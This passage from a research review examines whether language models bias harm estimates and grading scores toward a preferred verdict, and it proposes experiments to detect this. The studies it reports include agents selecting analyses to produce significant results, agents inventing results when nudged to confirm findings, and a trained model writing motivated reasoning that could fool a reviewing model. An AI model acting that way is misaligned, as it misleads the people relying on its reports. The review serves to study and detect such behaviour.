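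*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares models' ratings of harm with their ratings of how strongly they condemn an act. It reports only correlations, so it doesn't show whether the harm rating shaped the condemnation or the reverse. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) measured how much models' moral arguments focused on harm. The more the arguments focused on harm, the less acceptable the models rated the act, but the correlation was weak (−0.16 to −0.19). A focus on harm also differs from an estimate of its size, because a model can discuss a harm at length and conclude that it is small.

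### How reasons can be both influential and selected

The swaps in *MOREBENCH* suggest that a model's stated reasons influence its verdict. Other evidence, such as the probes that predicted judgments of social appropriateness before a model had written anything, suggests influence in the opposite direction. Both can happen in the same response, since a model's initial lean can influence which reasons it writes, and those reasons can then influence its final verdict.

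The experiment cannot show how the model selected its reasons, because an expert's argument replaces them. Similarly, a buyer who loves a house may list only its good points, yet a surveyor's report could still change their mind. That would show that reasons matter to the buyer, but it wouldn't show that the buyer's own list was fair.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that a model's verdict can shape its justification and that the justification can also shape the verdict, though it tested this in fact-checking rather than moral judgment. The model, LLaDA, fills in gaps in a text in any order, so the researchers could supply a verdict and let the model write the justification around it. When they supplied a wrong verdict, LLaDA defended it with faulty logic in 37 percent of cases and with invented facts in 13 percent. When they then supplied the corrupted justifications and let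 LLaDA fill in the verdict, it was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when it had sound justifications. When LLaDA wrote everything itself, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps and then wrote a justification, which it went on to use.

LLaDA works differently from models that write from left to right, and it invented facts in only a minority of cases. Differences between models may also explain some of the conflict in the evidence. *MOREBENCH* tested models trained to reason at length, and Kasat and colleagues found the smallest mismatch between reasons and choices in two large models of this type. In these models, the verdict may depend more on the reasoning and less on an initial lean.

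A combination rule guarantees that the estimates influence the verdict, but how the model chose those estimates remains an open question. To test whether the model estimated a higher price for Hank's windows because it leaned towards condemnation, researchers would have to change which verdict the model favours while keeping the windows and the damage the same.

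## Separate scores that follow an overall impression

A language model that grades texts, which researchers call a judge, might score an essay separately for grammar, argument and structure, and software then adds up the scores. Software also applies a rule to combine a model's harm estimates. In both cases, the separate numbers are useful only if the model assesses each quality on its own.

Human graders often let their overall impression of a piece of work affect their ratings of its separate qualities, which is called the halo effect. A teacher may mark an essay's grammar too generously because she likes the essay, or too harshly because she dislikes it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites studies of the effect in human raters going back to 1920. The same effect in harm estimates could matter a great deal, because rules often multiply the estimates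 together, and several small shifts in the same direction then have a large combined effect.

### Measuring a halo

A halo makes a judge's scores rise and fall together. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that model judges scored. Such correlations show a halo only to the extent that they exceed what the texts themselves would produce. A careful writer tends to have both good grammar and a clear argument, so a fair judge would also give correlated scores. Harms are similar, since driving faster makes a crash both more likely and more severe.

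*Residual halo* is an attempt to measure that excess. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, computed it for 12 model judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, having fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the scores. The judges graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. They gave every essay five scores from 0 to 200 in a single reply, and the scores add up to a total out of 1,000. The calculation has three steps:

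1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the one the judge gave. The remainder is called the residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals on every pair of criteria across all the essays, and average the ten correlations.

Suppose the statistical model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for grammar and 120 for argument, but the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are 40. The residual halo is high if the judge's higher-than-predicted grammar scores usually come with higher-than-predicted argument scores, and near zero if the two residuals are unrelated.

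Residual halo is better evidence than raw correlation, but it can still include some legitimate agreement between scores. A judge that finds an essay better on its merits than the other judges do will have positive residuals on several criteria at once. Two criteria may also overlap in what they measure.

### The essay-grading audit

The judges' raw correlations were between 0.48 and 0.79. Their residual halo was much lower, averaging 0.264 and ranging from about 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli first compared these figures with those of trained human raters who had graded English essays in two other collections. The human raters showed almost no residual halo in one collection and about as much as the average model in the other.

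This comparison seemed to put the models at or above the human range, but it mixed different essays, languages and criteria. The result reversed when Sunkavalli had the models grade the same English essays on the same criteria as the people and analysed all the scores together.

| Comparison | Model judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 in one collection, 0.26 in the other |
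| Same essays, first English collection | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second English collection | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters in either collection. The human figures also rose sharply between the two analyses, although the raters and their scores were the same, because the second analysis included the models when estimating each essay's quality. A residual halo of 0.264 therefore means little by itself, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a figure from another study. Sunkavalli considers the later comparison better but leaves the question open, partly because the check was added to the original plan after the first result came in.

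The audit does support the more modest conclusion that scores from a single reply share something beyond the measured quality of the essay. On a sample of 125 essays, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six of the models scored each criterion in a separate call. Part of the halo thus seems to arise because the model writes the scores together. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) similarly found that moving "coherence" within a list of four criteria changed the score GPT-4 gave it, because the scores the model had already written influenced the next one.

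Differences in severity were a larger problem in the audit than halo. All 12 models ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human totals, but the harshest model scored them 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays would have passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Repeated grading made a model's scores more stable but no closer to the human ones. A model that similarly overestimated harm would condemn many acts without favouring a verdict on any particular one.

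### When other criteria change a score

A halo is one way in which scores can depend on each other. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a broader one. A rubric is a list of grading criteria, and rubric interference occurs when the judgment on one criterion changes because of the others on the list. The researchers kept the text and the criterion the same and changed the list in four ways:

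- They judged the criterion alone and then as part of the full list.
- They compared a short list with a longer one that contained it.
- They changed the order of the criteria.
- They added irrelevant criteria taken from other conversations.

One test used medical conversations from HealthBench, which has about 11 yes-or-no criteria per conversation. The researchers used at most ten. Qwen3-32B gave the same answer for 89 percent of the criteria whether it judged each one alone or in the full list, but all its answers matched in only 36 percent of conversations. That is roughly the result to expect over ten criteria if each answer had an independent 11 percent chance of changing. Random variation explains little of the change, because every model gave the same answer at least 98 percent of the time when the researchers repeated a question unchanged.

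Interference grew with the number of criteria judged together. When Qwen3-32B scored scientific answers from 0 to 4, its scores moved by 0.20 points on average with two criteria and by 0.36 points with eight. A harm-benefit tree in SafetyAnalyst contains far more than eight labels, though nobody has run this test on one.

Judging criteria together can also move their scores apart, unlike a halo effect. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a question about business ethics. It gave comprehension and factual support 3 out of 5 each when it judged them separately, but 4 and 2 when it judged them together. In its comments from the separate grading, the model accepted that the underlying concept was accurate but found no citation. When it graded the criteria together, it wrote that the answer gave no factual evidence at all.

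Interference doesn't necessarily make the scores worse, either. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83 percent of criteria when it judged each one alone and 82 percent when it judged them together, while the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed slightly more often when it judged them together. Related criteria may sometimes supply useful context. But interference is still a problem for a combination rule, because a reviewer who disputes one estimate may be disputing a number that depends on the rest of the list.

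Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested for a halo more directly by trying to exploit it. They had a model rewrite stories to take advantage of judges' tendency to give similar scores on every criterion, with limits meant to preserve each story's meaning. Scores rose by at least half a point in 19 to 38 percent of these attacks, compared with 4 to 19 percent of cases where the story was unaltered. The two models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, were the most vulnerable. The rewriting might have improved some of the stories, so the rates are an upper limit on the effect of the halo.

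In a separate test, the same researchers gave judges dialogues with 20 known faults. Judges that considered all the criteria at once reported at most about 15, and judges that considered one criterion at a time reported one or two faults even when there were none. If harm estimators behave similarly, the number of harms they list may partly reflect how many they usually list.

### When an earlier score changes a new one

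A judge may also see a score from an earlier round, for instance when a system sends a rejected text back for revision. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for this with eight models and 20 fixed texts of decent quality. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

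- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- It added that the text was a revision.
- It also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which software had picked at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers made 192,000 calls in total. The table compares the last condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
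|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in average score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. For Claude, a shift of less than one point lowered the pass rate by 22 percentage points.

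The size of the earlier score often mattered less than its presence. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's scores fell from 5.00 to an average of 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have inferred that someone had already rejected the text, which would be reasonable, since the prompt presented the score as genuine and nothing indicated that it was random. The design also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring did not remove the effect, and on one summarisation task it increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63.

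Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem with labels. They gave GPT-4.1 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes by compliance with the rules. The model classified 167 messages correctly without help, but it switched to a wrong label on 17 of them when the prompt presented that label as an earlier result. Showing a model an earlier verdict before asking it for harm estimates could carry a similar risk.

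### Labels, verdicts and rewritten explanations

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied whether irrelevant labels change model judges' verdicts and stated reasons. In most of their experiments, a model wrote two summaries of a document, with the same content in different words. Five small open models then chose the better summary or declared a tie. The summaries had no labels, correct source labels, swapped labels, a meaningless badge, or swapped labels followed by the correct ones.

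Without labels, judges that gave a direct verdict almost never declared a tie, so they had to explain a preference between two texts that were meant to be equally good. This could easily lead to rationalization. When the researchers corrected the swapped labels, these judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, compared with 5 to 22 percent for judges that had first written down evidence they could not later edit. Judges also heavily rewrote their explanations when the labels changed but the verdict stayed the same.

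The high rate of changed verdicts is less conclusive than it looks. Swapped labels alone barely moved direct verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured, which is odd if the labels strongly influenced the judges. Perhaps the judges changed their answers after a correction because it implied that the first one was wrong. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals.

Their test with padded text is easier to interpret. Separate criteria gave these judges more ways to justify a preference for the padded summary. Adding redundant sentences to one summary shifted 4 to 11 percent of direct verdicts towards it. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised this to 9 to 14 percent. Between 48 and 70 percent of their explanations then reflected the planted cue, for example by describing the extra length as detail.

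Labels have also affected larger models. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, and text attributed to a person over text attributed to a language model. On a set of creative writing samples, swapping the labels "human" and "language model" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percent and Gemini's by 22 percent.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested sentencing, which is closer to moral judgment, and found a much smaller effect. It varied the prestige of an expert witness's institution and asked how likely a death sentence was on a scale from 1 to 10. Prestige changed the rating by 1.5 points in people, 0.6 in ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 0.1 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, ratings from the same model ranged from 3 to 9, so inconsistency was a bigger problem than prestige.

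### A halo without a preferred verdict

These judges' scores could all move together without being chosen to reach a particular outcome. The clearest case is the essay audit, where Sunkavalli applied the pass mark of 600 after the models had given their scores, so they could not have chosen scores to reach it. GPT-4.1 did have the pass mark in the anchoring experiment, but its scores on the creative-writing task fell from 5 to a little above 4, which is still a pass. If it had chosen its scores to justify the earlier rejection, they would have fallen below 4.

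The same could happen with harm estimates. A model that has just labelled one injury as severe might label the next one as severe too, without having judged whether the act was acceptable. Its estimates would be interdependent but not tailored, because no preferred verdict had changed them. But if the overall impression is moral disapproval, a halo would produce tailored estimates without any calculation, whether or not those estimates changed the verdict.

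It is hard to predict from grading studies how strongly an overall impression would affect harm estimates. When LLM judges give both separate scores and an overall verdict, they often base the verdict partly on something other than the scores. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the separate scores explain 74 percent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's overall verdicts but only 10 percent in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B. If a fixed rule computed the verdict from the scores, the scores would explain all of the variation. The impression behind the remaining variation might then no longer affect the verdict, or it might still affect it by changing the scores. These studies do not compare verdicts given by the judge with verdicts computed by a fixed rule.

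## What gives a model a preferred verdict

A model can tailor a harm estimate only if it has a preferred verdict, whereas a halo effect can pull estimates in the same direction without favouring any outcome. A model can acquire a preferred verdict from training, from the person asking, or from a role or instruction in its prompt. Experiments on training and user pressure have mostly measured changes in a model's reasoning or answers. Experiments with AI systems that analyse data also recorded the numbers those systems reported, which are more like harm estimates.

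### Training towards one kind of choice

Howe and Carroll trained a model to prefer one kind of choice and then told it to make the opposite one. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the researchers used the best and the worst to adjust it. They ran ten rounds of this training in each of five settings:

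| What training rewarded | What the written principles required |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Taking a gamble | Taking a guaranteed, middling outcome |
| Taking a guaranteed, middling outcome | Taking a gamble |
| A smaller reward now | A larger reward later |
| A larger reward later | A smaller reward now |

During training, the researchers regularly tested the model on new questions and gave it a list of principles that required the opposite of what training rewarded. In every setting, the model followed the principles less as training went on and more often wrote reasons why its choice agreed with them.

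To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose over training in all five settings. One of the two researchers rated 50 responses from one setting, matching Gemini's score in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. The agreement is close, but it comes from a single rater who knew the study's aim. Gemini also saw the principles, so it may have rated some reasoning as motivated simply because it led to a forbidden choice.

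When the choice was between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, a model that had learned to gamble used its reasoning to get around principles that required caution, and a model that had learned caution did the same with principles that required a gamble. A general preference for risk in Llama can't explain both results, so each model's preference most likely came from its training.

Some of the reasoning played down harms or invented benefits. One response justified writing a racist essay by claiming it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism. In another case, the model was supposed to follow principles that favored the greatest long-term benefit, but it took the immediate reward and said it might not even need the later one in a year. That remark resembles a tailored estimate because it lowers the value of a benefit that counted against the model's choice. Such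 reasoning can also mislead a weak reviewing model into approving the answer.

The models did not have to put numbers on harms, so the study shows distorted reasons but not whether estimates would shift too. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once. In four of the settings, the model had to give its preferred answer before working through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. Motivated reasoning usually still increased without this step, though less smoothly. The training was also extreme, since every example rewarded the choice that the principles later ruled out. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model this way, and they don't know what would happen if only 5 percent of the examples did this.

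### Pressure from users

Training can also make a model sycophantic, or inclined to agree with its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines how often models endorse what users have done. It warns that approving feedback from users can strengthen this tendency, because developers optimise models for users' immediate preferences. Someone who asks about their own conduct may therefore push a model towards a verdict of "acceptable" without arguing for it.

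In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models give way more readily to good advice than to bad. They gave nine models two-option questions, some factual and some moral, then repeated each question with a claim, given without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one option. The right answers to the moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of scenarios that people had labelled.

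The table shows how often the strongest wording changed an answer, averaged over the models. The first column covers answers that were initially right, and the second covers those that were initially wrong.

| Questions | Right answer abandoned | Wrong answer corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, with step-by-step reasoning | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Moral, with an instruction to judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% |

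On factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 20.9 percent of the helpful corrections and 6.4 percent of the misleading ones. On moral questions, the models followed both kinds at almost the same rate, a pattern Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. Reasoning made the models follow corrections more often, and telling them to judge independently made them do so less often, but neither helped them distinguish helpful corrections from misleading ones.

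A weakness of this conclusion is that, before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, calling them "right" or "wrong" is arbitrary, and the two rates should match however carefully the model weighs advice. GPT-4o's score of 48.6 percent is low enough to suggest a problem with the labels or with how the study turned the scenarios into two-option questions. This objection doesn't affect the simpler finding that models told only that others disagreed changed more than a third of their moral answers on average. The rate ranged from about one in ten for Llama 3.1 70B to about two in three for GPT-4o mini, and all nine models are now old.

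Kim and Flanigan also classified 500 responses in which a model reasoned step by step and gave in to a misleading claim. In 16 percent of the moral cases, the model reasoned to the right answer but gave the wrong one, an error close to non-entailment. In 82 percent, the claim had already influenced the reasoning. They labelled fewer than 2 percent "premise distortion", the category that sounds most like confabulation, though flawed reasoning can also involve altered premises. The pressure affected the models' reasoning, but the study can't show how often it changed what they presented as fact.

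Two-option questions also miss small shifts in a model's answer, which matter more for estimates. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then reminded each model of its answer and showed it an argument for a different position. The models closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap on average when that position was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 percent when it was at least four points away. Some of this movement may be reasonable, because the models had read an argument.

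If estimates of harm behave in the same way, pressure from a user would be most likely to change verdicts that were already close.

### Assigned viewpoints

A prompt can also give a model an opinion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, did this with coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs. One question the agents studied was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Half of the agents read a short paragraph giving them a pro-immigration view, and half read an anti-immigration one. All had the same survey data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously.

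Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, with all its earlier results in view, and at the end it chose one of the 100 models as its finding. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with the opposite view tended to report that immigration lowers it. The gap between the two groups was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Part of the gap between the agents remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures at random, which removed any real effect. Similar gaps appeared for questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

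The full logs show that the groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged over the next nine as the agents explored different kinds of analysis, and the final choice widened the gap further. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number of new arrivals gave positive results more often. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to use arrivals. Two agents with opposing views saw almost the same negative result early on. One treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support, and the other thought differences between countries had distorted it and that it needed further adjustment.

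A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of these analyses. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and most of them passed 31. A model pricing Hank's windows could similarly assume the original type of glass or the cheapest that fits, and a reviewer could accept either. Defining the quantity more precisely may not prevent tailoring, since a similar gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance exactly what the agents had to estimate.

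Newer models may be harder to steer in this way. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. They found much the same pattern on Sonnet 4.6, where 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a statistically significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. On the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

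### Instructions to find a favourable result

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question to compare the effects of giving agents an opinion and openly asking them for a particular result. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times under each prompt. Telling the agents to hold the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies barely changed their average estimates and had little effect on their conclusions.

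The request told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. It was much more effective on one of the agents.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, request | Codex, neutral | Codex, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
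| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Code's conclusions reversed while its estimates moved only slightly, and with so few runs that movement could be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to plans that had no rule for what would count as support. With the request, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared support. With the neutral prompt, nine plans had no such rule, but only two of those runs declared support.

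But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 declared support, so at least six of the eight that wrote down a rule must have declared support too. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, so a rule evidently gives little protection if the agent that wrote it can ignore it.

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) put a finished table of results in the prompt so that the model could not change the numbers. When they asked for brutal criticism of a study with a real effect, 97 percent of the reports wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none under a neutral request. When they asked for the most positive reading of a study too small to settle anything, every report misjudged the data, but mostly in the opposite direction from the request, by declaring too confidently that there was no effect.

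### Where pressure can act under a fixed rule

Miao and colleagues' results may differ from those of Alizadeh and colleagues partly because the agents had to deliver different things. Miao and colleagues asked for one estimate chosen from 100, so any bias had to show up in a number. Alizadeh and colleagues asked for a written conclusion about many estimates, which an agent could slant without changing the estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the estimates in a run, which could hide a biased choice among them. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of pressure, so this explanation is only plausible.

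When software applies a fixed rule to a model's estimates to reach the verdict, pressure on the model can change the verdict only through those estimates. Pressure that would otherwise have slanted the conclusion will not necessarily slant the estimates instead, because the model might state honest numbers and let the software produce an unwelcome verdict.

Some evidence suggests that pressure to reach a conclusion can affect the numbers a model reports. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect on anything, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no real effect, is at most 0.05. This threshold works like a break-even value, in that an agent cannot get past it by argument alone. An analysis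 chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5 percent of the time. The analyses the agents chose did so 54 percent of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 74 percent for Sonnet 5.5, 88 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98 percent for GPT-6-Luna.

The researchers then reran GPT-6-Luna on random portions of the data. It chose its original analysis again 10.1 percent of the time when that analysis's result looked at least as strong as before, and 0.3 percent of the time when it looked weaker. Its choice therefore depended heavily on the result. The same model ignored its assigned opinions about immigration, so resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence of resistance to another.

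The parallel with harm estimates is imperfect. These agents could see each p-value before choosing, whereas a model that estimates a repair cost may not know the rule or the break-even value. Any striking result would also have satisfied the request, not just a particular one. The effect also depends on the task. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known study of minimum wages, Sonnet 5.5 declined to pick one on that basis.

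Pressure to confirm a result can also lead a model to report numbers that did not come from any analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex reran the analyses of published papers. Under a neutral prompt, they correctly reported that they could not complete some of them. When the prompt nudged them to confirm the papers' findings, they filled the gaps with plausible but wrong results, using figures from the papers. Their overall accuracy held steady or improved, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

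Models probably also tailor estimates more when the estimates leave more room for judgment. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, but searched for them when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The agents inflated their results more when the research design left more choices open. Vague harm labels may be easier to tailor for the same reason.

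None of these studies applied the same pressure with and without a fixed rule, so the idea that a rule diverts pressure into the estimates remains an inference. To test it, researchers could put a model under the same pressure in two conditions, one where it writes its own verdict and one where software computes the verdict. The rule would be diverting the pressure if the estimates shifted further when software computed the verdict, and blocking it if they were the same in both conditions.

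## Tests that separate tailored estimates from honest ones

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether language models tailor their harm estimates. Such an experiment would have to change which verdict a model favours, or which estimates would produce that verdict, while keeping the harm the same. Researchers could do either with existing models, without access to their activations. They have already compared models' estimates with known values, and models' stated probabilities with their choices, but these are weaker tests and have mostly been done outside moral judgment.

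### Assigning a favoured verdict at random

Suppose researchers write a few hundred stories like Hank's, each about damage to someone's property. For each story, they would:

1. Describe only the property and the damage in one chat, and ask what the repair would cost. This is blind elicitation, because the model sees no offer, rule or moral question.
2. Toss a coin to choose a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
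3. Open a new chat, present the full story in a way that makes the model favour the chosen verdict, and ask for the repair cost in the same words as before.

They would then find the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the answers from the third step:

estimate = a + b · (blind estimate) + c · (assigned verdict)

- *Assigned verdict* is 1 for "unacceptable" and 0 for "acceptable".
- *b* shows how closely the estimates follow the blind ones.
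- *a* is a constant that applies to both verdicts, so it absorbs any fixed effect of telling the full story.
- *c* is the average gap between estimates given under the two verdicts, for damage with the same blind estimate.

If *a* were −220 dollars, *b* were 1 and *c* were 300 dollars, a model assigned "acceptable" would estimate 480 dollars for windows with a blind estimate of 700 dollars, and a model assigned "unacceptable" would estimate 780. If the break-even value were 500 dollars, these estimates would fall on either side of it, so the formula would return the verdict assigned by the coin flip.

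Assigning the verdict by coin toss allows *c* to measure tailoring. High estimates and condemnation normally go together even when a model is honest, but the coin toss puts cheap and expensive damage into both groups equally often, so a consistent gap between the groups must come from the assigned verdict. The blind estimates account for most of the difference in price between a mailbox and a house, which makes a small gap easier to detect, though the comparison would be fair without them. If the remaining variation were about 15 percent, the researchers would need roughly 140 stories per verdict for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 5 percent. They would fit the logarithms of the prices to express *c* as a percentage.

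A gap between the two groups' estimates does not show which group's estimates shifted. A third group with no assigned verdict would help, although the story alone may make a model favor one verdict.

The difficult step is to make a model favour a verdict without telling it anything about the damage. If the prompt mentions that a neighbour condemned the act, an honest model could reasonably infer that the damage was bad. Liu and Ditto's essays on execution avoided this problem by giving no facts about the effects of execution. An essay arguing that it is wrong to damage other people's property could do the same here.

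Researchers could also show the model a verdict and present it as the model's own earlier answer, since whose answer it is seems to matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when it could see that answer. The effect vanished when the researchers credited the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind 33.2 percent of the time with the answer in view and 31.3 percent with it hidden. A verdict credited to someone else might therefore fail to create any preference, and *c* would be zero for that reason alone. To guard against this, researchers should also ask for a direct verdict in a separate chat to confirm that the assignment worked.

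Some findings suggest that *c* would be above zero. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes earlier work by Zhuang and colleagues, who found that models skewed their evaluations of neutral features towards the option they had chosen. Models could skew an estimate of repair cost in the same way, though a price leaves less room for interpretation than a neutral feature.

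*Sparks of Rationality* steered models towards disgust and asked them to rate how wrong an act was, how much punishment it deserved and how harmful it was. Disgust reliably increased condemnation, and the link between harm ratings and condemnation largely held. That link would hold whether disgust inflated the harm ratings or left them unchanged and raised condemnation of every act by a similar amount. Comparing harm ratings of the same acts with and without the steering would distinguish the two.

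A large *c* would show how a favoured verdict affects estimates, but not how often models favour one in normal use. If the prompt told the model to defend a side, *c* might also reflect obedience, because a model playing an advocate could state numbers it would not otherwise give.

### Changing the rule and keeping the facts

Another test keeps the model's preferred verdict fixed and changes how far an estimate has to move to support it. In the damage example, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the break-even value from 500 to 1,000 dollars. The windows haven't changed, so an honest estimate of 700 dollars should stay the same.

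| | β is 2, break-even at $500 | β is 1, break-even at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | $700 | $700 |
| Model that favours "acceptable" | just under $500 | $700 |
| Model that favours "unacceptable" | $700 | just over $1,000 |

A model that favours "acceptable" needs to lower its estimate only when β is 2, because an honest estimate already gives that verdict when β is 1. A model that favours "unacceptable" needs to raise its estimate only when β is 1. In both cases the estimate is higher when β is 1 than when β is 2, so researchers could detect tailoring without knowing which verdict the model favours.

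An honest model might also raise its estimate as β falls. β covers the trouble and hurt feelings that come with the damage, so a model given a low β might treat these as uncounted and add them to the price. Defining the cost as only the glazier's bill would reduce this problem. The researchers could also include a wide range of damage. This misunderstanding should raise the estimates for all kinds of damage, whereas tailoring should have its largest effect on damage worth between 500 and 1,000 dollars, where the change in β reverses the honest verdict.

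Changing γ would be a useful control because it doesn't change the break-even value. If a model adjusts its estimates only to reach a particular yes-or-no verdict, changing γ should not affect them. If estimates moved as much with γ as with β, the model would probably be responding to any change in the formula.

The rule-change test can detect only models that use the rule. A model that has no information about β, or that adds 100 dollars to every repair estimate because of a bias against vandalism, would give the same estimates under both versions and pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model's estimates are honest. The coin-toss experiment could detect the added 100 dollars.

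Yamin and colleagues came close to running this test when they told models how bad each kind of diagnostic error would be before asking for a probability of illness. How bad the errors are relative to each other determines the probability above which a model that cannot defer should diagnose illness. This threshold is 10 percent if a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two are equally bad. If a model's honest estimate is 30 percent but it favours "not ill", it would have to state a probability below 10 percent to justify that verdict in the first case, but could stay at 30 percent in the second. The paper reports shifts in probability without their direction, so its results cannot show this pattern. An analysis of the direction, grouped by the model's usual diagnosis, could show it.

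### Shifts caused by wording

Estimates can also change with the phrasing of a question, which could look like tailoring if the two groups in an experiment received different questions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied this with prices. They described a customer's tastes to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. In the other, they showed two offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make them equally attractive.

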